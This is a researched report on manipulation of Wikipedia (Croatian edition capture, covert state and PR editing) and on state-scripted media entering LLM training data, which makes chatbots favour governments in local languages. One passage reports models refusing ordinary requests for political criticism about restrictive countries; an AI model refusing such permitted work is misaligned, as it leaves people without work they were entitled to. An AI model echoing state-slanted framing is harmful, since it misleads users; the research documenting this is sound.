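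A general quality check would probably have missed much of this. In a 2011 study, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 subject experts compare 250 randomly chosen Croatian Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and 2% clearly not neutral. The study dates from the start of the group's control, so later results may have been worse. But most encyclopedia articles cover subjects such as chemistry, rivers and football, which a group concerned with a few hundred articles on national history can leave alone.

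### How the neutrality policy survived

The neutral point of view is one of the Five Pillars, the principles that all Wikipedia editions share, and the group never had to repeal it. An opponent could have quoted it at any time, but the administrators decided whether a blog was a reliable source, whether removing it was vandalism, and whether the person who complained should lose their account. One member of the group also edited a far-right web portal and passed off his own publications as reliable sources.

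Once the group controlled those decisions, it could follow the rule of proportion and still slant its articles. In the example of the collapsed bridge, the maintenance theory would get equal weight only if editors disqualified eleven accounts. On a normal edition, an attacker would have to win that argument eleven times at a public noticeboard, whereas an administrator who can block anyone who objects could disqualify the accounts without winning the argument.

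Šobota (2026), a University of Zagreb lecturer, uses the case in the outline *Disinformation, Platform Governance, and Critical Information Literacy* to argue that disinformation can lie in a system's governance as well as in its content. Students learn to check whether an article cites its sources, but that check would not have exposed the problem with the Jasenovac article, which did cite them.

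A developer's neutrality rule has the same weakness, because whoever ranks the sources in a search index could change the answers without changing the published rule. Croatian editors could at least see each deletion in the edit history, which critics later used to reconstruct what had happened. Chatbot users have no equivalent record of changes to the index.

### Why the other three editions escaped

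Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are mutually intelligible, and many linguists treat them as standard forms of one language. Each has its own Wikipedia edition, and an older Serbo-Croatian edition serves speakers of all three. The Foundation's assessment attributed the capture partly to these separate editions, which let editors sort themselves by political outlook and left each edition without people who would disagree. Kharazian and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, since the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split and no group took either over completely.

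The researchers interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian and one on the English. The other five had roles across editions and included elected volunteers and a member of the Foundation's staff. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes and built an explanation from them. They also read machine translations of the Croatian and Serbian editors' discussions about governance and found the same themes.

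| Edition | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month | Value to nationalists, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | High |
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | High |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | Low |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | Low |

Nationalists gain most from an edition with many readers and a community receptive to national stories. The Bosnian edition had too few readers to be worth much effort. Most Croatian internet users never see the Serbo-Croatian edition, and an interviewee described its contributors as refugees from the quarrels on the other editions.

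That leaves the Croatian and Serbian editions, which had about equally many readers. Kharazian and colleagues attribute their different fates to two early choices by the communities. One was how freely to share power. On the Serbian edition, a founder initially made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. The editors who gained these roles held varied political views, and one interviewee estimated that about half were liberals and half right-wingers. This mix caused arguments but also prevented either side from taking over. The researchers connect it to earlier findings that politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles on political subjects than like-minded groups did.

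The other choice was whether to write down limits on power. The Serbian edition adopted rules for appointing and removing administrators. Only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits could vote, which made it harder to rig elections with sockpuppets. Serbian volunteers also set up a legally registered local association, Wikimedia Serbia. It did not control articles, but its public work attracted newcomers and made outsiders more likely to notice a takeover.

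Unlimited openness could have been dangerous, because under the Serbian founder's approach ten allies who arrived together could all have become bureaucrats in two months. Kharazian and colleagues recognise this risk but argue that the formal rules contained it. They therefore consider an edition most at risk when it is a valuable target, has a closed leadership and relies on personal relationships, and at moderate risk when it has only one of those two institutional weaknesses.

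The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effects of its parts, because the only two editions that were valuable targets differed in openness, rules, outside organisation and size. The Croatian edition had little more than half as many active editors as the Serbian, partly because fewer people speak Croatian and partly because the group drove editors away. The interviews were in English, since none of the researchers spoke the local languages fluently. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the capture did not reply to the researchers, so the account of the group's motives comes from its opponents and outsiders.

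The Bosnian edition may not have avoided capture as clearly as the study suggests. According to Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?*, a group of Bosnian historians and political scientists began adding articles with academic sources there in March 2021, and administrators deleted much of their work, sometimes within seconds. The academics blamed the far right, but administrators delete new text for many reasons, and speed alone does not prove a political motive. Still, a small group could control an edition with 44 active editors, so its low value to nationalists would do little to protect it if somebody wanted control.

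### How outsiders broke the group's control

Editors had been complaining about the edition's bias since about 2007, and newspapers since 2010. In September 2013 *Jutarnji list*, a Croatian daily, ran a front-page story about a Facebook page devoted to exposing the edition. Two days later the education minister told students not to use the Croatian Wikipedia. Wales said that complaints about its bias were nothing new. Newspapers and ministers can't remove Wikipedia administrators, and the people who could were members of the group, so it stayed in control for another seven years.

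Opponents therefore had to go outside the edition, and they opened requests for comment on Meta, a site where volunteers from all Wikimedia projects discuss shared problems. The assessment called the earlier attempts there an "evident failure" and found no adequate alternative. Each edition governs itself, and the Foundation's staff rarely intervene. Few people on Meta can read Croatian, which must have made it hard to decide who was right about a disputed article.

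In November 2020 another request for comment finally led to Kubura's ban from every Wikimedia project. Blablubbs, a participating editor, objected to the whitewashing of history and the "draconian crackdowns on dissent", and said that Kubura had an "army of socks". The sockpuppets probably helped the case for a ban a good deal, because an outsider can judge whether one person is running dozens of accounts without knowing anything about Jasenovac. In March 2021 other members of the group lost their administrator rights.

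The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the volunteers' discussion. The Foundation began planning its assessment during that discussion, and the author started work only in February 2021. In a comment under the article, Smallbones gives the volunteers all the credit for ending the group's control after ten years, with little help from the Foundation. Smallbones thinks the assessment might shorten the next case to three or four years, however. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of splitting a shared language into separate editions.

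The assessment recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging again. A merger would bring back people who disagree, and Wales had long thought the split was a mistake. But Croatian speakers would have to accept that their language is a variant of Serbo-Croatian. A reader who commented under Smallbones's article flatly rejected that idea and compared the languages to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. Choosing administrators jointly seems the better first step, because it would add outside votes without settling what to call the language.

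Repairing the edition took longer than removing the administrators. It had basic rules on administrators' conduct by July 2022, but its blocking policy was still only a proposal that October. One new administrator reported spending so much time dealing with vandalism that little was left for writing rules. More than 200 people a month made at least five edits in the period after the group lost control, but by July 2024 the number had fallen to about 135. The decline is worrying because the assessment warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

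The Croatian case is the best documented, but Kharazian and colleagues point to similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. Editors alleged that a few people on the Azerbaijani edition made decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, blocked opponents, and rewrote articles on the Armenian genocide. The discussion on Meta-Wiki closed in July 2019 after one administrator lost their position, and a volunteer official acknowledged that the edition's problems went beyond that administrator.

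### The Chinese edition

The Foundation acted more directly on the Chinese Wikipedia. In September 2021, after an internal investigation, it banned several people, including administrators, from all its projects and removed user rights from others, citing "infiltration concerns". According to Kharazian and colleagues, later reporting alleged that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in administrator elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case with physical assault.

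None of this establishes that the Chinese government directed them. People can promote their government's view because they believe it, because they fear the consequences of not doing so, or because somebody has told them to, and the resulting edits may look the same. The government had ways to pressure editors, but that isn't evidence that it recruited them. It has restricted access to Wikipedia since 2004, and it blocked the Chinese edition in 2015 and the whole site in 2019, so people in mainland China have to get around a state block to edit.

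The Foundation could act without settling the question, since assaulting a volunteer or rigging an election justifies a ban whatever the motive. But its internal investigation left outsiders much less to check than the Croatian case did. Anyone who doubts the verdict on the Croatian group can read old versions of the Jasenovac article and the public discussion that led to Kubura's ban. Secrecy may be unavoidable when witnesses fear violence, and Eissfeldt had said a few months earlier that the Foundation might have to work through a few trusted users in such cases.

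Whether a state directs a group still affects what happens after a ban. The Croatian group depended on friendships that had taken years to form, and its members would be hard to replace. A government determined to control an edition could replace banned editors with new ones.

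## Editing Wikipedia on behalf of governments

A government can change a few dozen articles by paying someone to edit them or relying on volunteers who already agree with it, without controlling an entire edition as the Croatian group did. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found few cases of illicit editing that had been clearly traced to a state. The clearest were edits from government offices' internet addresses, which an official acting alone could have made. The record of edits usually doesn't show who wanted a change made.

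### Wording, sources and procedure

The simplest technique is to change an article's wording. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, somebody changed the title in the English article's summary box from "2022 Invasion of Ukraine" to "2022 Liberation of Ukraine". *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) reports a subtler change to the same article. An editor interviewed for the paper said that pro-Russian editors gave Vladimir Putin his full title but called the Ukrainian president just "Zelenskyy".

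Changing which sources an article cites can have a longer-lasting effect, because other editors use those sources to decide how much space each view deserves. If someone removes the citation behind a true but damaging claim, another editor may later delete the claim in good faith. Someone can also add weak sources. One of Miller and colleagues' interviewees said that paid editors commonly pay low-quality news sites to publish an article, then cite it on Wikipedia.

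Editors can also wear opponents down with procedural arguments. Wikipedians call the selective use of rules "wiki-lawyering". The editors who withheld Zelenskyy's title argued that an article need not repeat the word "president" after its first use, and the editor who wanted equal treatment gave up after many days. Experienced pro-Russian editors also reported their critics to administrators for pushing an agenda. Pro-Ukrainian editors used similar methods. When someone asked for the summary box on Donetsk to show Russia as the de facto country and Ukraine as the legal one, one of them blocked the change by citing a lack of reliable sources and a style rule about first sentences.

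| Technique | What the public record keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changing wording | Every version of the sentence, with the account and the time | Who asked for the change |
| Changing sources | Every link that someone added or removed | Whether somebody paid for the cited article |
| Wearing down opponents | Arguments and complaints on talk pages and noticeboards | Private threats, and the edits that tired people never made |

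An article's edit history records every change to its wording and sources. A program can search for links to known domains, such as those of the pro-Russian Pravda network, which have turned up in Wikipedia. Procedural pressure is mostly recorded on other pages, where each complaint may look reasonable on its own. When an opponent gives up, the article's history shows only that the edits stopped, which looks the same as agreement.

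### What 86 banned accounts changed

Miller and colleagues worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, and CASM Technology, a company that builds tools for studying online manipulation. Their report came out of a contest that the US State Department sponsored. They began with the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, to which 1,766 users had made 7,905 edits between early 2014 and 1 March 2022. Wikipedia had banned 89 of those users, including three malfunctioning bots, which left 86 accounts.

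Smallbones explains in *From Russia with WikiLove* that these accounts are a convenient place to start because outside researchers don't have to judge for themselves who broke the rules. But only 41 of the accounts lost their access over suspected sockpuppetry or a checkuser's findings. Others lost it for abusing fellow editors, repeatedly adding unsourced claims or vandalising pages. The sample may therefore include rule-breakers who had no interest in Russia's reputation.

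The researchers mapped the 86 accounts' other edits, 794,771 in total across 332,990 pages. They linked each account to the pages it had edited and kept the 22,335 pages that at least two accounts had edited. Clusters appeared around aviation, around Judaism and Poland, and around Iraq, Libya and the Islamic State. Such a map may expose one person who spreads edits over several accounts to avoid attention, and the Islamic State cluster did include known sockpuppets. But it will also group people who just share a hobby. The researchers illustrate the tactic by quoting a sockpuppet investigation about articles on airports and iPhones.

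The 86 editors had made 681 edits to the war article itself, or 8.6% of its total. Analysts looked up the 347 web domains that these edits linked to and classed 37 as state-sponsored or state-affiliated. They read all 22 edits that linked to those 37 domains and judged 16 contentious and consistent with Kremlin information warfare. Some of the 16 made pro-Western accounts sound less objective, or Kremlin accounts sound more objective. Others added reports that supported Russia's description of events, historical background that favoured it (for instance on the fall of the Ukrainian president Viktor Yanukovych in 2014), or Kremlin quotations and press releases.

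The core evidence is therefore 16 edits, about 0.2% of all the edits to the article. That share is a poor measure of their influence, because a slanted sentence may stay up for years or disappear within minutes. It's also hard to tell whether 16 is a lot, since the researchers did not examine users in good standing for comparison.

They classed the sources fairly loosely. The list of 37 domains includes RT, Sputnik and the Kremlin's own site, but also Ukrinform, which is Ukraine's state news agency, and the American conservative sites TheBlaze and WND. This hardly matters for the 16 edits, because analysts read them. It matters more for a wider count of edits in which the 86 accounts had added state-affiliated links anywhere on Wikipedia. There were 2,421 such edits on 667 pages. A list of traffic collisions had the most, with 243, while the article on the 2014 Crimean crisis had 70. The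 article on the racing driver Daniel Ricciardo had 19, and the one on Crimea's political status had 18. Someone who cites a Russian news agency for a bus crash is probably just using it as a news source.

The method looks more promising as a way of finding leads. It found an unblocked, unregistered editor who had added the same link as two known sockpuppets and repeated one sockpuppet's edit almost word for word.

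As on the Chinese edition, the edits alone do not show whether an editor is a paid agent or a sincere nationalist. "We haven't attributed suspicious editing activity directly to the Russian state," Miller said in The Record's *Researchers*, adding that the team was never going to be able to. Some news reports still treated the network of accounts as proof of Russian government editing. Smallbones objected that the network showed pro-Russian bias but not who had commissioned it. Smallbones does think that some Russian agents edit Wikipedia, but bases this on journalists' investigations of individual cases.

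### What experienced editors saw

Between October 2023 and January 2024, Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 expert editors of English Wikipedia, including three administrators, who had spent much of the war dealing with such edits. The editors described heavy disruption from both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian accounts, but none had direct evidence that either government was involved. One thought that if this was a government campaign, "at best it would be a disorganized information campaign".

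The interviewees' opinion carries more weight because some of them had seen what they took to be state editing elsewhere. In articles on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over, one editor had noticed recruitment on Facebook, text copied from government press releases, and photographs of Azerbaijan's president that presumably only an official photographer could have taken. Another suspected that the pro-Russian editors of 2014 to 2016 were paid. They worked only in office hours and went from article to article making the same change, such as calling Donetsk a Russian city. When administrators blocked them, they did not protest and a new account took over, whereas pro-Ukrainian editors argued and appealed. The same interviewee saw no sign of paid editing on either side after the 2022 invasion.

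These are sensible clues, but they work best against clumsy operations. A government could tell its editors to keep irregular hours and to complain when blocked. The interviewees may also have been too trusting, since Wikipedia's guidelines ask them to assume good faith.

They credited much of Wikipedia's resilience to the restrictions on who could edit. Within 12 hours of the invasion article's creation, only extended confirmed users could edit it, and in October 2022 the community applied the same rule to every article on the war. Newcomers could still comment on talk pages, where editors closed or removed unproductive threads. The list of perennial sources also helped, because editors had rated RT, Sputnik and TASS generally unreliable before the invasion and could reject most Russian state media without a new argument. So many people watched the main article that vandalism rarely went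 unnoticed.

The 13 interviewees disagreed about how well these measures had worked. Six thought Wikipedia had done a decent job, three were lukewarm, three were mostly negative, and one gave no opinion. The critics pointed to minor articles that few people watch, and to experienced editors who knew the rules well enough to exploit them. Restricting an article does not keep out accounts that already have the required 500 edits. One interviewee had come across about eight to ten pro-Russian accounts of this kind and others only two or three, but even these few took up a lot of time. Checking one editor's many small articles on battles meant opening every citation, and often the source did not support the sentence.

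Kurek and colleagues suggest several reasons why no clear operation was found in the interviews. Russia may have concentrated on Telegram and TikTok, tried Wikipedia and given up when the restrictions came in, or deliberately made its editing look uncoordinated. It may also have cared more about censoring Wikipedia than influencing it. That last possibility seems more likely since November 2026, when Russian prosecutors warned that they could declare the Wikimedia Foundation an "undesirable organisation" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’*, 2026).

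Leaked documents also show Russian operators looking for a way around Wikipedia's editors. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, to copy Wikipedia onto its own sites and insert Russia-friendly text into the most-read pages. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such copies could last without enough editors to keep them up to date. Still, the plan makes sense if getting propaganda past Wikipedia's own editors now takes too much effort.

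### A public relations firm and its contractor

Edit histories rarely show who paid for an edit, but people who worked on the job sometimes do. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had paid a contractor to edit Wikipedia for its clients through a network of 26 accounts. *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* quotes a former PR employee: "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." Wikipedia tolerates paid editing if the editor discloses it and follows the other rules, so the secrecy suggests that these edits did not comply.

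Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* summarises the alleged changes. Before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, the firm's subcontractors buried references to critical reporting on the country and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. They promoted one side of Libya's divided government over the other. They also removed evidence that a billion-dollar project with money from the Gates Foundation had failed, so the work was not only for governments.

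An editor can bury a fact without deleting it, for example by moving it down the page or surrounding it with favourable detail. Every statement may still be true and sourced, and another editor who looks only at the change may see nothing to revert. On Citizen Lab's page about the investigation (2026), its researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them, and that the text is very hard to take back once it has spread.

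Volunteers had banned the accounts in 2024, well before the story appeared. But the old text of one affected article, on the Gates-funded Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), was restored only after TBIJ's report, according to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026). A ban stops an account from making new edits but leaves the old ones in place until somebody checks them, so the client may keep benefiting from edits it paid for long after the contractor has lost the accounts. When TBIJ reported a different editor, who had removed material from the article on the former British ambassador Peter Mandelson, volunteers banned two accounts and restored the material.

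The Portland story also drew attention because the firm's founder, Tim Allan, was then the British prime minister's communications chief. Allan resigned in February 2026, but *Is time running out for Wikipedia?*, a blog post by the Wikipedia consultancy Beutler Ink, links the resignation to revelations about Mandelson and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so the resignation is not good evidence of the consequences of secret editing.

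Testimony from inside a firm can connect an account to a contractor and the contractor to a client, which Miller and colleagues could not do. But it may not show that a government asked for the edits. Officials can ask a firm to improve their country's reputation without mentioning Wikipedia, and can later say truthfully that nobody in the ministry edited anything.

### Sixteen bans and the claim of Saudi infiltration

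The Wikimedia Foundation can investigate with technical data that journalists and academics don't have, but it publishes few of its findings. On 6 December 2022 it banned 16 users for conflict-of-interest editing in the Middle East and North Africa. It said that some users with "close connections with external parties" had made coordinated edits to advance the aims of those parties, which it didn't name.

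A month later, DAWN's *Saudi Arabia* (2023), a press release issued with the Lebanese rights group SMEX, accused the Saudi government of infiltrating Wikipedia by recruiting the site's highest-ranking administrators in the country. DAWN, a rights group that the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi co-founded, cited unnamed sources close to Wikipedia and to two imprisoned editors. According to the press release, all 16 banned users were Saudi.

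The Foundation replied that the press release contained "material inaccuracies". It said that its investigation had not found Saudi infiltration and had not mentioned Saudis acting under their government's influence. It also said that all 16 were very unlikely to live in Saudi Arabia. Kolbe and JPxG (2023), in *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia*, confirm some of the errors. Six of the 16 contributed to the Persian Wikipedia rather than the Arabic one, and only seven were administrators. News reports introduced other mistakes. For example, Context's *Wikipedia Middle East editors ban shows risks for creators* described the bans as the firing of 16 administrators, although administrators are volunteers.

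On 16 January 2023 DAWN scaled its claim back to at least nine users in Saudi Arabia, seven of them administrators. It also gave examples of edits by banned administrators. Some softened the description of the Saudi government's detention of Khashoggi, and others promoted the country's sovereign wealth fund and The Line, the crown prince's planned city. These edits are good evidence of a pro-government slant, but they don't show that a ministry asked for them.

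The Foundation's denial was also narrower than some headlines suggested. Failing to find infiltration does not rule it out, and the Foundation never explained who the external parties were if they were not connected to the Saudi government. Kolbe and JPxG also reject its claim that Wikipedia's administrators have no ranks. The Arabic edition had only 26 administrators before the bans, and two of the banned users were also bureaucrats and checkusers. Three of the four founders of the Foundation's official affiliate in Saudi Arabia were among the 16. This evidence indicates that well-placed editors served some outside interest. It is plausible that they served the Saudi government, but nobody has publicly proved it.

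The imprisonment of two editors, Osama Khalid and Ziyad Alsufyani, makes editors' motives harder to judge. Saudi authorities arrested them in 2020, and a court sentenced Alsufyani to eight years and Khalid to five, then raised Khalid's sentence to 32 years in September 2022. DAWN's sources say the two were imprisoned for adding information about the persecution of activists. The Foundation says the arrests and the bans are unrelated, which may well be true. But anyone who edits from Saudi Arabia and knows about those sentences has a strong reason to write what the government would like, even if no official contacts them.

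The Arabic Wikipedia community voted 38 to 2 to condemn the Foundation's methods. In its statement, the community opposed manipulation of content but also objected to secret complaints and unexplained bans, and asked the Foundation to share what it knew without endangering anyone. The Foundation replied that it had to limit disclosure to protect users. That is a good reason to keep names and locations private, but a weaker one for withholding the edits, since anyone who knew which edits to look for could already read them in the public histories.

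### Estimating what nobody catches

A study of banned accounts covers only people Wikipedia has already caught, and a list of bans doesn't show what share of manipulative accounts that is. If volunteers catch half of them, 100 bans imply 200 accounts, but if they catch a tenth, the total is 1,000. Some of the 86 accounts in the study of the war article may have had no connection with a government, so 86 is not a minimum for state editing either.

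Bans also give a distorted picture of the techniques manipulators use. Suppose that 100 accounts paste in links to Russian state media and another 100 argue skilfully on talk pages, and that volunteers catch 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. A researcher who studied only the banned accounts would conclude that nearly nine in ten manipulators paste links, when the true share is half. The interviews with expert editors partly correct for this, since they cover disruptive accounts that kept their access for a long time. But the editors could describe only what they had noticed, and one estimated that hundreds of thousands of articles in the subject area are on nobody's watch list.

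Researchers could estimate what share of manipulators volunteers catch if they had a second list of manipulators from an independent source. If a leaked invoice named 20 accounts and volunteers had already banned 15 of them, the rate for that kind of account would be about three quarters. Volunteers had found the Portland network's accounts first, which is encouraging, but suspicious editing on Wikipedia had prompted TBIJ's investigation, so the reporters were more likely to find a network that had already attracted attention. A random sample of edits by users in good standing, especially on neglected articles, would be slower to check but less biased.

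The share of government editing that gets caught has probably changed over time as well. In The Conversation's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), the researcher Ryan McGrady reports that English Wikipedia had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has slightly more than 800, not all of them active. The number of contributors has stayed at about 40,000 since 2010, while the encyclopedia has grown to more than 7 million articles. A fall in bans for government editing could therefore mean either that governments were doing less of it or that fewer people were looking for it.

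## State media in training data

A government that wants its wording in Wikipedia has to get it past other editors. Most web pages enter a training corpus without such review, because crawlers copy whatever they can reach. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated how much government-written news gets into these corpora and whether it changes what chatbots tell people. The paper combines six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

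China suits this kind of study because researchers can trace some of its news to the officials who wrote it. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, and both party and commercial papers print them. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 of these articles from 2012 to 2022, which some of the team had identified in earlier research. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries news from official sources. They call all of this state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it.

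### How much of a corpus matches state text

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open training corpus that draws on Common Crawl and contains nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents. A program compared each document with the state-coordinated articles and counted a match when the two shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among the pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

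More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain, so a developer who excluded all of those sites would still keep about 88% of them. The ten domains with the most matches include the State Council's website and the Xinhua news agency, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Usually a page shared only some passages with a state article. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts "until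 it looks like part of the broader information environment".

The researchers found that CulturaX contains about 41 times as many documents matching state text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. But this ratio counts state text anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own domain, and removing duplicates may have deleted Wikipedia pages that other sites had copied. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state text, the ratio fell to about 12, which is a fairer comparison and still a large difference. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the team wrote for general readers, gives only the ratio of 41.

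The 1.64% figure is probably too low as a measure of state influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese government writes or approves. Match rates were higher when the researchers used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of state television news. But those sources also carry plenty of routine reporting, so a match with them is weaker evidence of government scripting.

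### Whether commercial models learned it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state text in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were common in state-coordinated articles and distinctive of them, gave each model the first half, and checked whether it produced something very close to the second half. One phrase begins with a call to be guided by Xi Jinping's thought, and a model supplied the slogans that follow, about "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences".

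The five models in this test, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, such as copyright notices. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so the rates are good evidence that the phrases were in it. The rates do not show how much state media the training data contained, because the researchers picked the phrases that models were most likely to memorise. The phrases could also have come from unofficial sources, such as the machine manufacturer's website.

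### Adding state media to a small model

Only the companies can run the ideal experiment, which would train a commercial model with and without the state text and compare the results. The researchers instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small and now very old model from Meta that had been trained on hardly any Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, covering similar topics in the same years, and a third on general Chinese web text without the matching documents. They then trained all the versions in the same way, in English, to follow instructions.

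The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the model without extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, a version's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, though less so, which means that some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

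| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country with a "people's democracy" |

The most useful comparison is between the two news versions, because both were trained on state-controlled reports about similar events. Scripted news still had the stronger effect. Waight and colleagues suspect that a model learns ideas more easily when many documents phrase them the same way, as scripted news does.

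One of Nature's anonymous referees objected that commercial models learn differently. Their training data is vast and varied, the referee argued, and government text is a small part of it alongside neutral and critical writing, so it is unsurprising that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda agrees with it. The researchers replied that government text makes up a larger share on sensitive subjects, and that their model had gone through instruction training after being trained on the propaganda. They conceded that they could not reproduce commercial training from outside. They also warn that documents used late in training probably influence a model more than earlier ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can push a model's answers towards the government, but it does not measure how far such news has pushed the answers of ChatGPT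 or Claude.

The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the extra documents. It spread to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean. These languages share some of their tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. If commercial models learned from state media in a similar way, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

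### The same question in Chinese and English

In November 2023 the researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in pairs, reading both in the same language after translation, without knowing which prompt language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. The researchers had registered the design in advance, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the results.

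They extended the test to more questions and models, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The Chinese-language answers about China were more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

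Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people ask. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half asked for a text such as a school essay or a work document. If people post those texts online, the next crawler may collect the same phrases again.

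A difference between answers in two languages doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. English-language writing about China may be too harsh. People in China who write without any instructions may also think better of their government than American journalists do, which Waight and colleagues recognise as a rival explanation. In the Llama experiment, general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, which gives this explanation some support. But scripted news had a stronger effect, which suggests that national outlook is not the whole explanation.

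### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the gap, the gap should be wider in countries that control their media more. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Vietnam and Turkmenistan qualify. Spanish-speaking countries do not, because Spanish text comes from many media systems. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. They compared each country's gap with its score on the World Press Freedom Index.

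In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each country's language and did not find the same pattern, so it is unlikely that some languages simply make a model more favourable to every government.

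The audit found only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. For example, their citizens may be afraid to criticise the government online, even if no official ever alters or removes what they write. Waight and colleagues would probably count this as part of the influence they describe, which consists of removing critical text and producing favourable text. The audit can't separate the effect of removing text from the effect of producing it.

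Political restrictions can also affect a model's answers without changing the mix of its training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study by Meta's independent Oversight Board. The board's researchers gave ten commercial models identical prompts asking for political criticism, such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer countries, even though the researchers were in Australia. In some refusals, the models' reasoning mentioned laws against insulting a king. The more likely cause here is what a model has learned about a country's laws, combined with its training on what to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so developers can apparently prevent such refusals.

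### Newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had largely retired its models. The team therefore repeated the main tests on models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put the results on a companion website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, every commercial model gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions.

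The result for other countries held up too. Across 38 countries, now including China, the team found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the models were in the local language than in English. This is a very close relationship, since a correlation of −1 would put all the countries exactly on a downward line, but it doesn't measure how large the gaps between languages are.

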